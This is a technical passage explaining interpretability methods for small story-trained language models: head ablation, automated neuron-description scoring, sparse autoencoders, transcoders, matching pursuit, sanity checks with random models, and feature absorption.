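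The heads may well raise the probability of objects already in the story, which would help prediction because stories repeat them. But an attention map can't confirm this, because it shows only the attention weights, and what a head adds to the residual stream also depends on the value vectors. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes 0.2. The second token contributes more than twice as much, even though it would look faint in the map and the first would look dark.

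Eldan and Li also report that some heads specialise in generating nouns, verbs or punctuation. This claim is about the model's output, so testing it requires measuring that output.

### Removing a head

Researchers usually measure a head's effect by ablating it, but Eldan and Li didn't ablate any heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, but that interventions are needed to find out which heads cause a behaviour.

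In the banana model, the experiment would compare the probability of "banana" after "the" with and without the "banana" head, over many stories about different objects. The model has only 16 heads, so a researcher could test every one in minutes. Such experiments are still easy to get wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found this by auditing one on the smallest GPT-2, which has 144 heads.

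Researchers trying to remove one attention head can zero the wrong numbers. In a model with a width of 1,024 and 16 heads, each head normally produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a list of 1,024 and multiplies it by the output matrix, which mixes the heads together. Setting a head's 64 numbers to zero before this multiplication removes the head, but setting 64 numbers to zero afterwards removes a slice of every head's output and leaves most of the intended head in place. This mistake is easy to miss because zeroing afterwards is a natural way to write the code, and the code runs without an error.

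A head will also look irrelevant to a task if the model already fails at it, because removing the head can't make performance much worse. Counting correct answers can hide an effect too, because the probability of the correct answer can fall from 0.98 to 0.6 without changing the model's top choice.

Among 144 heads, some will appear to matter by chance, so a researcher who picks the strongest head and reports its effect on the same examples will overstate that effect. To avoid this, researchers can choose heads on one set of examples, test them on another, and compare them with random heads and with other heads from the same layer. Five heads in GPT-2 passed this test on a copying task, but the evidence that they were specific to copying was not robust.

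*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses a similar design on Pythia-14M, which is about the size of a story model but was trained on general text. It looks for heads that attend to the word that settles an ambiguous word's meaning. From these, it picks the heads in layer 3 whose attention to that word rises as the model gets better at telling the meanings apart. It then ablates them and, as a control, heads in the same layer whose attention did not rise.

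Controls have to be comparable to the parts being tested. Korznikov and colleagues report that removing the 11 neurons in their circuit lowers the probability of "eat" after the prompt about hungry Jack to 20 percent of its original value, while removing 11 random neurons leaves it at 99.8 percent. But at most about 1 percent of the model's neurons can be active on that prompt, so 11 random ones will usually all be inactive already. Choosing the 11 random neurons from the active ones would be a harder test.

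Ablation can also identify important heads that nobody would have chosen from an attention map. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked heads in Pythia models by how much ablating them changed the probability of the correct token. Many of the top heads, especially early in training, attended to the first token from every position. The paper left these heads out to focus on ones with interpretable behaviour. That is reasonable if the goal is to explain a particular pattern, but it makes the model look more interpretable than the ablations suggest.

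### Scoring descriptions by prediction

Reading neurons by hand is slow, and people judge their own descriptions leniently. The AutoInterp procedure uses a language model to describe a neuron and then predict, from that description, which of 20 new passages activate it. Korznikov and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to do this for 100 random neurons in each model and averaged the share of correct answers.

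They applied it to three ordinary story models as well as to their Sparse Transformer. All have five layers and a width of 256, and the ordinary ones have no limit on how many neurons can fire. They differ in the number of MLP neurons per layer:

| Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 | 11.3 |
| 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 12.1 |
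| 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 | 13.3 |

Guessing gives 10 correct answers out of 20. The middle row is the most relevant to published story models, because most transformers have four times as many neurons per layer as residual stream dimensions. For a typical neuron in such a model, the description adds about two correct answers. The Sparse Transformer, which was built to have readable neurons, scores 0.866.

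The confidence intervals suggest that the average of 0.605 comes from a few very predictable neurons rather than from every neuron being slightly predictable. If all 100 neurons had the same underlying accuracy, the interval would extend about 0.02 on either side of the average, but it extends about 0.05. In the extreme case where each description is either perfect or useless, average scores of 0.565, 0.605 and 0.667 would mean that 13, 21 and 33 percent of descriptions were perfect.

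These numbers are hard to reconcile with Eldan and Li's impression that neurons in story models typically have a clear role. If only 21 percent of neurons were readable, the chance that three arbitrary ones would all be readable is about 1 percent. Their model may have been unusual, but more likely they used an easier test. Almost any neuron's top five or six tokens have something in common, especially in a corpus as repetitive as TinyStories.

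The trend in the table is also some evidence against Eldan and Li's claim that parts have a meaningful function when a model has few neurons or few layers, since the model with the fewest neurons has the lowest score. The intervals of neighbouring rows overlap, so the trend isn't certain, but superposition would predict it, because with more neurons, fewer features have to share one. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, likewise found that giving small artificial networks more neurons per layer made their neurons more monosemantic. If story models are easier to read, the simplicity of the stories is a more likely reason than the small number of neurons.

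### What a low score leaves open

AutoInterp tests only whether passages can be sorted into those where a unit is active and those where it is silent, and an ordinary neuron can score badly on this for more than one reason. Paulo and colleagues developed this style of scoring for the units of sparse autoencoders. Those units are silent on nearly all text, so most of the information is in whether they are active. A neuron in an ordinary model may fire on a large share of tokens, with much of the information in how strongly it fires, which this scoring doesn't measure.

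A score can also be too high, because the language model judging the description only has to predict whether the neuron fires somewhere in a passage, not on which token. Paulo and colleagues suggest adding a second test, called fuzzing, in which the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are right. A description that names the correct word but misses the context it has to appear in can do well on fuzzing and worse on the passage test, so running both helps to show what is wrong with a description. Neither test would necessarily settle whether Eldan and Li's neuron 54 responds to "a name after 'named'" or "the first appearance of the protagonist". The two descriptions give the same answer on most passages, unless the passages where the neuron doesn't fire include a story that introduces its protagonist in some other way.

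Single scores are also noisy. A judge who guesses at random gets 12 or more out of 20 right about a quarter of the time, so a score of 0.6 for one neuron could easily be due to chance. The average over 100 neurons is still informative.

Some units are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues describe an autoencoder unit in Gemma 2, a model from Google, that scores only 0.6 on the passage test. No simple description covers the text that activates it, but when it is active the model tends to write words related to reputation. Some of the story-model neurons with scores around 0.6 could be like this. To find them, a researcher would have to change each neuron's activation and describe the effect on the generated text, which Paulo and colleagues call intervention scoring.

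### Neuron descriptions and model size

Eldan and Li were comparing small models with larger ones, so low scores for story models don't refute their claim. Larger models could score lower still, and Korznikov and colleagues did not score any large model in the same way. The models in the table also differ from Eldan and Li's, with five layers instead of eight and four times the width, and the 100 neurons came from the whole model instead of mostly from one layer.

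OpenAI's project provides the best evidence on model size, though it used a different measure. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and then used it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The score was based on the correlation between predicted and real activations. Just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most scored poorly.

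The project also covered models of other sizes, and its descriptions worked less well for larger ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that the scores "plummet" as the model under study grows. This is the direction Eldan and Li's claim predicts. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain, and scores do fall with depth, so part of the effect of size may come from larger models having more layers.

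It is less clear what the decline means. A neuron in a large model may get a low score because it responds to several unrelated things, or because it responds to one thing that is too complicated for a short description or that people have no word for. OpenAI raises both possibilities. Only the first would make the large model's neurons worse units of analysis, since the second is a problem with the descriptions. A fair test would use the same procedure to score a story model and a large model, each on text like its training data, and would compare neurons from matching depths.

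### Neurons in a model with 8 billion parameters

Neurons in large models have turned out to be more useful than their reputation suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest story models. They asked how many neurons it takes to account for a behaviour, and whether fewer sparse autoencoder units could do the same, rather than whether each neuron has a clear description.

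Their main test was subject-verb agreement. The model reads "The parents" and should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". Let *m* be the score the model gives to the correct verb minus the score it gives to the wrong one, before the scores become probabilities. To rank neurons, they estimated each one's effect as

(activation after "The parents" − activation after "The parent") × (change in *m* per unit of activation).

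The second factor is a gradient, which a standard algorithm can compute for every neuron at once, avoiding the need to ablate hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one. The method that worked best, called RelP, first replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations that hold for the given prompt, for example by fixing the attention weights at their values on that prompt.

They then kept only the top-ranked neurons, set every other neuron to its average activation, and measured

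faithfulness = (*m* with only the chosen neurons − *m* with none) / (*m* with all neurons − *m* with none).

A circuit of about 200 neurons brought this measure close to its ideal value of 1. Removing only those neurons destroyed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Circuits built from autoencoder units needed to be about the same size.

Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they measured neurons at the output of the MLP. That output is the sum of all the neurons' output vectors, so each entry mixes contributions from every neuron and has no particular meaning. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, before the summing, and this change alone made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

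They also looked at individual neurons, using questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, their method picked out 257 neurons. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, generally as the group's name suggests. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. On most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

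These interventions on a much larger model are stronger evidence about what a neuron does than anything in Eldan and Li's comparison, but they don't show that the model's neurons are generally readable. The 23 neurons were chosen because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 were left out. Even among the 23, one neuron in the group that promotes "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

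A small circuit can also contain polysemantic neurons. One of the 200 neurons for verb agreement could belong to the circuits for fifty other behaviours without changing the test result. Low AutoInterp scores in story models therefore don't rule out small neuron circuits there. Arora and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a new way of breaking a model into sparse units should first check how well the plain neurons do.

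## Training a sparse autoencoder on a story model

If superposition explains why most neurons are hard to describe, researchers should look for features in directions that run across many neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations. Researchers began applying SAEs to language models in 2023, and trying one on a story model takes little compute compared with most language models. Ehrenborg's *TinyStories SAE* provides scripts for training an SAE on TinyStories-33M using a laptop, collecting the passages that activate each latent most, and asking GPT-4 how clear the pattern in those passages is.

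### Encoder, decoder and loss

Dictionary learning treats each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The directions for "hungry", "loud noise" and "sorry" were known in the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, but in a real model nobody knows the directions or which of them are present on a given token, so the SAE has to learn both from sample activations.

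Let *x* be an activation vector with *m* numbers. The encoder converts it into *p* latent activations, where *p* is usually larger than *m*:

*z* = ReLU(*W x* + *b*).

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

*x̂* = *z*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z<sub>p</sub>d<sub>p</sub>* + *c*.

Each *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of one latent and normally has length 1. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions, and leaves the language model unchanged. In the original design, it minimises

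loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z<sub>p</sub>*).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, increases the loss when latents are active. Without it, an SAE with two latents per dimension, one for positive values and one for negative, could copy any vector exactly without helping to explain it.

The penalty also shrinks the activations of the latents that stay on. Suppose a token has a single feature of strength 1 and the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. If *z* is the latent's activation, the SAE minimises (1 − *z*)² + *λz*, which is smallest at *z* = 1 − *λ*/2 instead of 1. A larger *λ* switches off more latents but shrinks the others further. Because *λ* only indirectly controls L0, the average number of active latents per token, a researcher usually has to train several SAEs to reach a target L0.

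Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the L1 penalty with a TopK encoder, which fixes the sparsity directly by keeping the *k* largest latent activations on each token and setting the rest to zero. The drawback is that a predictable token gets as many latents as a complicated one. A variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. Another, JumpReLU, learns a threshold below which a latent stays off.

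### Predicting an MLP's output with a transcoder

An SAE trained on an MLP's output describes what the MLP added to the residual stream but not how it computed it. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but its target is the MLP's output, which it predicts from the MLP's input:

loss = ‖MLP(*x*) − *x̂*‖² + sparsity penalty.

A trained transcoder can therefore stand in for the MLP, with thousands of rarely active latents in place of its neurons. This is especially convenient in a model without layer normalisation, such as TinyModel. If latent *i* in an early transcoder has the output direction *d<sub>i</sub>* and latent *j* in a later one has the input vector *w<sub>j</sub>*, the direct effect of *i* on *j* is

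*z<sub>i</sub>* × (*w<sub>j</sub>* · *d<sub>i</sub>*).

Only *z<sub>i</sub>* depends on the text. The dot product comes from the weights alone, so a researcher can list a latent's strongest connections without running the model. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses this kind of split to study circuits. It found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on interpretability, sparsity and faithfulness in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

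Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found transcoder latents significantly more interpretable than those of SAEs trained on the same model and data. They also proposed a skip transcoder, which adds a linear function of the input to the prediction and reconstructs the output more accurately. The linear function can capture the nearly linear part of the MLP's computation, but no latent describes what it captures. Crosscoders extend the transcoder idea to several layers or several models at once. Korznikov and colleagues built their Sparse Transformer to test whether transcoders are also better at finding a model's own units.

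### Activations, dictionary size, sparsity and data

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) trained three kinds of SAE on a four-layer TinyStories model and gives a compact example of the choices involved:

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Activations | residual stream after the second layer |
| Dictionary size | 4 × width of the residual stream |
| L0 | 100 |
| Tokens per training step | 5,000 |
| Training steps | about 40,000 |
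| Total | about 200 million tokens |

The residual stream after the second layer contains everything the model has computed so far, but it mixes the contributions of all earlier components. An SAE on the output of one attention block or one MLP isolates what that block added. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) covered all three kinds of activation in another four-layer TinyStories model. Ready-made dictionaries may not be available for all three. Nabeshima, for example, has trained some for TinyModel's residual stream but has not added them to the published package.

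Dictionary size determines how finely the SAE divides the model's features. *Learning Multi-Level Features* trained dictionaries of six sizes, from 30 to 10,000 latents, on the same four-layer model. Small dictionaries have to combine features, while large ones split broad features into narrow ones and are prone to feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. A large dictionary also makes the SAE large relative to the model. At a width of 768, an SAE with 10,000 latents has 15.4 million weights, more than half as many as TinyModel's four layers combined.

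The right L0 isn't obvious either. A higher value gives a better reconstruction but leaves more latents to interpret on every token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) looked for a point beyond which more active latents would improve reconstruction very little, but found only a smooth trade-off. The paper takes this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts.

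In the matching-pursuit study, an L0 of 100 is high for such a small dictionary. If the model's width were 256, the dictionary would have 1,024 latents, and about a tenth of them would be active on every token. The SAE would then use 100 latents to describe a vector of 256 numbers. With so many active latents, a low reconstruction error is easier to reach and is weaker evidence that the latents match features.

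The 200 million tokens are a large training set by 2023 standards. The SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features* used 5 to 50 million activation vectors, and a training run took less than an hour on one GPU. The 200 million tokens are also less than one pass through TinyStories, so no text has to be repeated.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the number of tokens needed depends on the goal. Working with models much larger than story models, they compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. With 25 million tokens, reconstruction was very close to that of the 500-million-token SAEs. But for one SAE design on Gemma 2, only 2 percent of latents at 5 million tokens, and 29 percent at 50 million, had a close one-to-one match in the 500-million-token SAE. A story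 model's narrower text might require less data, but anyone who wants to name individual latents should still train the SAE again, on more data or from a different random start, and check which latents reappear.

### Checking a trained SAE

Reconstruction error is the easiest check. Researchers often report it as explained variance,

1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − mean of *x*‖²),

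which is 0 if the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. This measure gives every direction credit for its size, though a large direction may have little effect on the model's predictions and a small one may matter a great deal.

A more relevant check is to splice the reconstruction into the model: replace *x* with *x̂*, run the remaining layers, and see how much the prediction loss rises. Many researchers convert the result into a percentage called the loss recovered:

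(loss with zeros − loss with *x̂*) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

Replacing the output of the last MLP in a two-layer TinyStories model with one SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by about 25 percent. Zeroing the output raised it by 115 percent, so the reconstruction recovered about 78 percent of the loss added by zeroing.

The percentage can make an SAE look better than it is, particularly on the residual stream, because zeroing the stream badly damages the model's predictions. TinyStories-1M has a loss of about 2.3. If zeroing the stream made the model assign equal probability to all 50,257 tokens, the loss would be 10.8, and an SAE that recovered 95 percent of the difference would still raise the loss by 0.43. Among Eldan and Li's models with a width of 768, going from four layers to one raises the loss by only 0.34. Reporting the rise in loss itself is safer.

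Some latents never fire. With a ReLU encoder, a latent that is off on every token gets no training signal from its own activations, so it tends to stay off. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 500,000 tokens. This rule can count a latent for a very rare feature as dead. A latent that fires on average once in a million tokens has about a 60 percent chance of not firing in a given 500,000.

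The last check is whether a person or AutoInterp can label the latents. Labelling latents has the same weaknesses as labelling neurons. For instance, Braun and colleagues tested descriptions only on passages that strongly activated a latent, so an overly broad description could still score well.

Ghosh and colleagues found no consistent improvement in AutoInterp scores as they added tokens. They also tried picking activations that were as different from each other as possible instead of at random. This raised AutoInterp scores in 79 percent of comparisons but made reconstruction worse, so an SAE can become easier to describe while representing the model less accurately.

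### Matching pursuit

*From Flat to Hierarchical* replaces the ordinary encoder because it computes all latents in a single step. The three features in two dimensions show why this is a problem. An encoder that takes the dot product with each direction gives "hungry" and "loud noise" half their correct values when they occur together. Better weights can't fully solve this, because no single ReLU unit can return 1 whenever "hungry" is present, alone or with either of the others, and 0 when it is absent.

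Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, chooses latents one at a time. It starts with the whole vector as the remainder *r* and repeats three steps:

1. Find the latent whose direction *d<sub>j</sub>* has the largest dot product with *r*.
2. Add that dot product to the latent's activation.
3. Subtract (*d<sub>j</sub>* · *r*)*d<sub>j</sub>* from *r*.

On (0.5, 0.87), the stored vector for "hungry" and "loud noise" together, the two features are tied, so suppose that the algorithm starts with "hungry":

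| Step | Latent chosen | Amount added | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hungry | 0.5 | (0, 0.87) |
| 2 | loud noise | 0.75 | (0.38, 0.22) |
| 3 | hungry | 0.38 | (0, 0.22) |
| 4 | loud noise | 0.19 | (0.09, 0.05) |

After four steps, "hungry" is at 0.88 and "loud noise" is at 0.94, and both approach the correct value of 1 with more steps. Each step lowers the squared length of the remainder by (*d<sub>j</sub>* · *r*)², so the error can never rise. The process is slow because a simple implementation has to search the dictionary again for every latent it adds.

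The paper's main experiments use artificial data and vision models. On an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts, the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the links between general and specific concepts and the similarities among specific ones, as long as those similarities were not too strong. The ordinary SAEs lost one or the other. The authors say they did not aim to propose a better SAE, and they call the language results preliminary.

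One experiment on the story model compared matching pursuit with an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE, all with an L0 of 100, and then varied how many latents each could use after training. As the limit increased, the L1 SAE's error fell and levelled off. The TopK SAE's error fell up to 100 latents and then rose sharply, presumably because its decoder had learned to combine only 100 at a time. Matching pursuit's error kept falling past 100. With matching pursuit, a researcher could therefore train one SAE and choose the sparsity later.

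Matching pursuit guarantees that the error won't rise, but the error can still level off, as it did in early checkpoints. Its continued fall is therefore a result of training. The dictionary's directions also overlapped more than those of the other SAEs, but the directions used together on a token overlapped less. This fits the idea that matching pursuit can keep closely related directions and select among them.

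None of these measurements depends on what a latent means. The paper does not label the story model's latents, so it is still unknown whether matching pursuit finds features in stories that are easier to interpret.

### Training on the model's predictions

Ordinary SAEs try to reproduce activations, including parts that the rest of the model ignores. In 2024, Braun and colleagues tried to fix this with end-to-end training. They put the reconstruction into the model during training and minimised

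KL(predictions with the SAE, original predictions) + sparsity penalty,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The SAE no longer has to match the activation at its own layer, only to produce the same predictions. This creates a new risk: the altered activations could reach the right predictions by a route through the later layers that the model doesn't normally use. A second version therefore adds a penalty for differences in the activations of all later layers.

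Most of the experiments used GPT-2 small. Three SAEs at the same layer, with similar effects on the prediction loss, compare as follows:

| Training target | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

End-to-end training more than halved the number of latents needed per token. But the SAE trained only on predictions disturbed the later layers much more than the ordinary one did, and it learned quite different latents when trained from a different random start. The version with the extra penalty largely avoided both problems. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE.

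Braun and colleagues also tested TinyStories-1M, on the residual stream halfway through its eight layers. End-to-end SAEs again needed fewer latents for the same rise in loss. But most of these runs used the version without the extra penalty, and the team did not repeat most of its other analyses, so there is little evidence on whether the story model's latents are stable or preserve its normal computation. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) has since argued that a short period of fine-tuning is enough, which would remove most of the extra compute.

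### A null result and some alternatives

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested whether a large dictionary is necessary. A model may have no more features than dimensions, with the features pointing in different directions from the neurons. Rotating and rescaling the activations would then be enough to reveal them.

The method works backwards from the last layer. In each layer, it first uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find and drop directions along which activations hardly vary. It then measures how a small change in each remaining direction would affect the next layer. From these measurements, it computes new directions that should each affect as few features in the next layer as possible, and drops any that have no effect.

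The method worked on a small network for modular addition and helped with an image classifier, but not with language models. In TinyStories-1M, the team could remove more of the interactions between features than with PCA alone before the loss rose by 0.1, but many interactions remained and the features were no easier to interpret. Results on GPT-2 small were similar but noisier. The team had used more data for the story model, so it couldn't tell whether the clearer gain came from the model's small size or the extra data.

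Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, contrary to their starting assumption. The null result is consistent with superposition, but it could also come from the way the method picks its directions.

Other methods decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) applied one to an attention block in an 8-million-parameter TinyStories model. It used 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each, so it could only pick up patterns that fit within a sentence or two. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) recovered a known two-step circuit from a toy transformer and found parts of GPT-2 small's weights related to golf and basketball.

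*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposed all 24 weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The method could use up to 38,912 simple components but needed only about 10,000. The model was trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, but it has the same depth and width as TinyStories-33M, so a similar experiment on a story model should take a manageable amount of compute.

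### Over 400 latents with the same main neuron

An early exploratory study examined how SAE latents relate to neurons in a two-layer, 33-million-parameter TinyStories model. Its SAE was trained on the neuron activations of the last MLP and had 32,768 latents, about 30 of them active per token. Each latent's direction has one entry per neuron, so dividing each squared entry by the sum of the squares gives that neuron's share of the direction. The study took this measure from *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, which had begun with the expectation that many features would involve only a few neurons.

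In the story model, most of the latents examined were spread over more than ten neurons. The study also recorded which neuron had the largest share of each latent. For 475 latents, this was neuron 703. If the latents were spread evenly over a few thousand neurons, each neuron would have the largest share for only around ten.

The 100 or so latents with the strongest activations were fairly easy to label. Some responded to "Once upon a time" or "The moral of the story", others to excited sentences about to end in an exclamation mark, and others to verbs ending in "-ing". But neuron 703 was only a small component of these latents. The 50 latents that pointed most strongly towards the neuron were harder to interpret.

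This makes the model hard to interpret one neuron at a time. The tokens that most activate neuron 703 would show a mix of many unrelated patterns, and zeroing the neuron would slightly disturb hundreds of latents at once. The clearest latents would also be hard to find by looking at any single neuron.

But a neuron can come first without contributing much. If neuron 703 is strongly active on a large share of tokens, the SAE has to reproduce that activity, and hundreds of latents may each carry a little of it while being unrelated to what the neuron represents. The labels are one person's informal judgement, with no comparison against random directions. The result also does not rule out small neuron circuits like those Arora and colleagues found in Llama.

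The study also had an accidental control, because a coding error for a while fed activations from the model's first layer into an SAE trained on its second. Even then, the tokens that most activated a latent sometimes seemed to have something in common. This suggests that readable latents alone are weak evidence that an SAE has found what the model uses.

### SAEs on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this concern in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and trained SAEs on the randomized models. These models had learned nothing about language, so an SAE couldn't find learned features in them. Yet in many cases, descriptions of latents from the randomized models predicted the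 latents' activity about as well as descriptions of latents from the trained models did.

A likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own consistent vector. A latent that responds to the word "dog" can therefore score highly with the description "the word 'dog'". When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance. The SimpleStories team saw the same effect with their probes when they randomised a model's weights.

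The problem may be less severe in story models. Random models scored relatively low at the smallest Pythia sizes, and the gap between them and trained models narrowed as size increased. Heap and colleagues also note that an earlier test on one-layer transformers clearly separated random models from trained ones. But these small models learned from general text. In a corpus as repetitive as TinyStories, detecting single words and stock phrases may earn an even higher score.

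Heap and colleagues found a measure that does distinguish trained models from random ones. They computed the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which measures how widely the activation is spread. A latent that fires only on "dog" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on four different words has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers respond to more abstract properties. In random models it stayed low. High entropy doesn't prove that a latent is abstract, because a latent that fires on unrelated words also has it, but the measure can help identify an SAE that has learned little more than the vocabulary.

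### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. The paper began with artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A TopK SAE matched 99.9 percent of them, so the task was solvable. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is probably the case in language, TopK matched 43 percent and the other three designs matched 7 to 9 percent. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, so explained variance did not reflect this difference.

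They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 with some parts held at or near their random starting values. One version fixed the decoder's directions, and another fixed the encoder's weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move only while its cosine similarity to its starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched normal ones, with an average AutoInterp score of 0.88 against 0.90. They also did as well as normal SAEs at editing single facts, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

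The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, because its latents can move a long way towards real features. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

The fully frozen versions did noticeably worse on most tests. For one SAE design, explained variance was 0.85 with normal training, 0.79 with soft-frozen directions and about 0.6 with either the encoder or the decoder frozen. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents had AutoInterp scores above 0.7. But frozen SAEs came close to normal ones on the task of finding a single latent that indicates a concept such as sentiment. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate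 with almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs themselves. They did not test transcoders. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for using SAEs to find concepts that nobody had thought to look for. The criticism is less of a problem for this use if researchers treat a latent as a hypothesis and confirm it by another method.

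Control experiments take little compute on a story model. A researcher can train the same SAE on a copy of the model with random weights, retrain the original SAE from several random starts, and keep the latents that recur across those runs but don't appear in the random-weight copy. Ablating those latents tests whether the model's predictions depend on them.

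## Keeping general concepts in a large dictionary

As a dictionary grows, it has more latents for specific features, but its latents for general concepts can stop firing on some instances of those concepts and then disappear. Nabeshima (2024), in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, traced this in TinyModel by training SAEs of increasing size on the same activations from the residual stream entering the last layer.

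In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female names, "she", "her" and "girl", as well as on rarer words such as "aunt", "queen" and "doll". An SAE with 1,000 latents had a very similar one, except that it often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue". Another latent fired on "Sue", and a third fired on "Lily" and a few similar names such as "Luna". In larger SAEs, no latent fired on most female names. The closest match in an ordinary SAE with 25,000 latents fired only on forms of "she".

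*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) had already reported such gaps in the SAEs of larger models and named the problem feature absorption. Nabeshima uses "fragmentation" for the complete break-up of a general latent into specific ones. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for almost the reverse case, in which "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into one shared direction for fruit.

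Absorption makes a latent's description inaccurate unless it lists the exceptions. Fragmentation hides more, because if every name has its own latent, a researcher looking at the active latents can't tell that the model groups some names as female. A circuit that uses this grouping would show up as a hundred separate name latents. Switching to a small SAE restores the general latent but loses the individual names, and some circuits may need both at the same point in the model.

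### Why the sparsity penalty produces gaps

Suppose that the model represents "female" as a direction *f* and whatever is specific to "Lily" as a direction *g*, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector is *f* on "she" and other female words, and *f* + *g* on "Lily". An SAE with two latents can reconstruct these vectors perfectly in two ways. Over 100 female words, 20 of which are "Lily", they compare as follows:

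| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | *f* | *f* |
| Direction of latent 2 | *g* | (*f* + *g*)/√2 |
| Active on "she" | latent 1 | latent 1 |
| Active on "Lily" | latents 1 and 2 | latent 2 |
| Total number of activations | 120 | 100 |
| Sum of activations (L1) | 120 | 108 |

Absorption gives the same reconstruction with fewer active latents, so training favours it. One negative weight in the encoder is enough to produce the gap. For example, if latent 1 computes ReLU(*f* · *x* − *g* · *x*), its activation is 1 on "she" and 0 on "Lily".

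Nabeshima used a logarithmic penalty instead of L1, but absorption lowers that penalty too. A TopK encoder has no sparsity penalty, but absorption makes room for another latent among the *k* that can be active, which improves the reconstruction.

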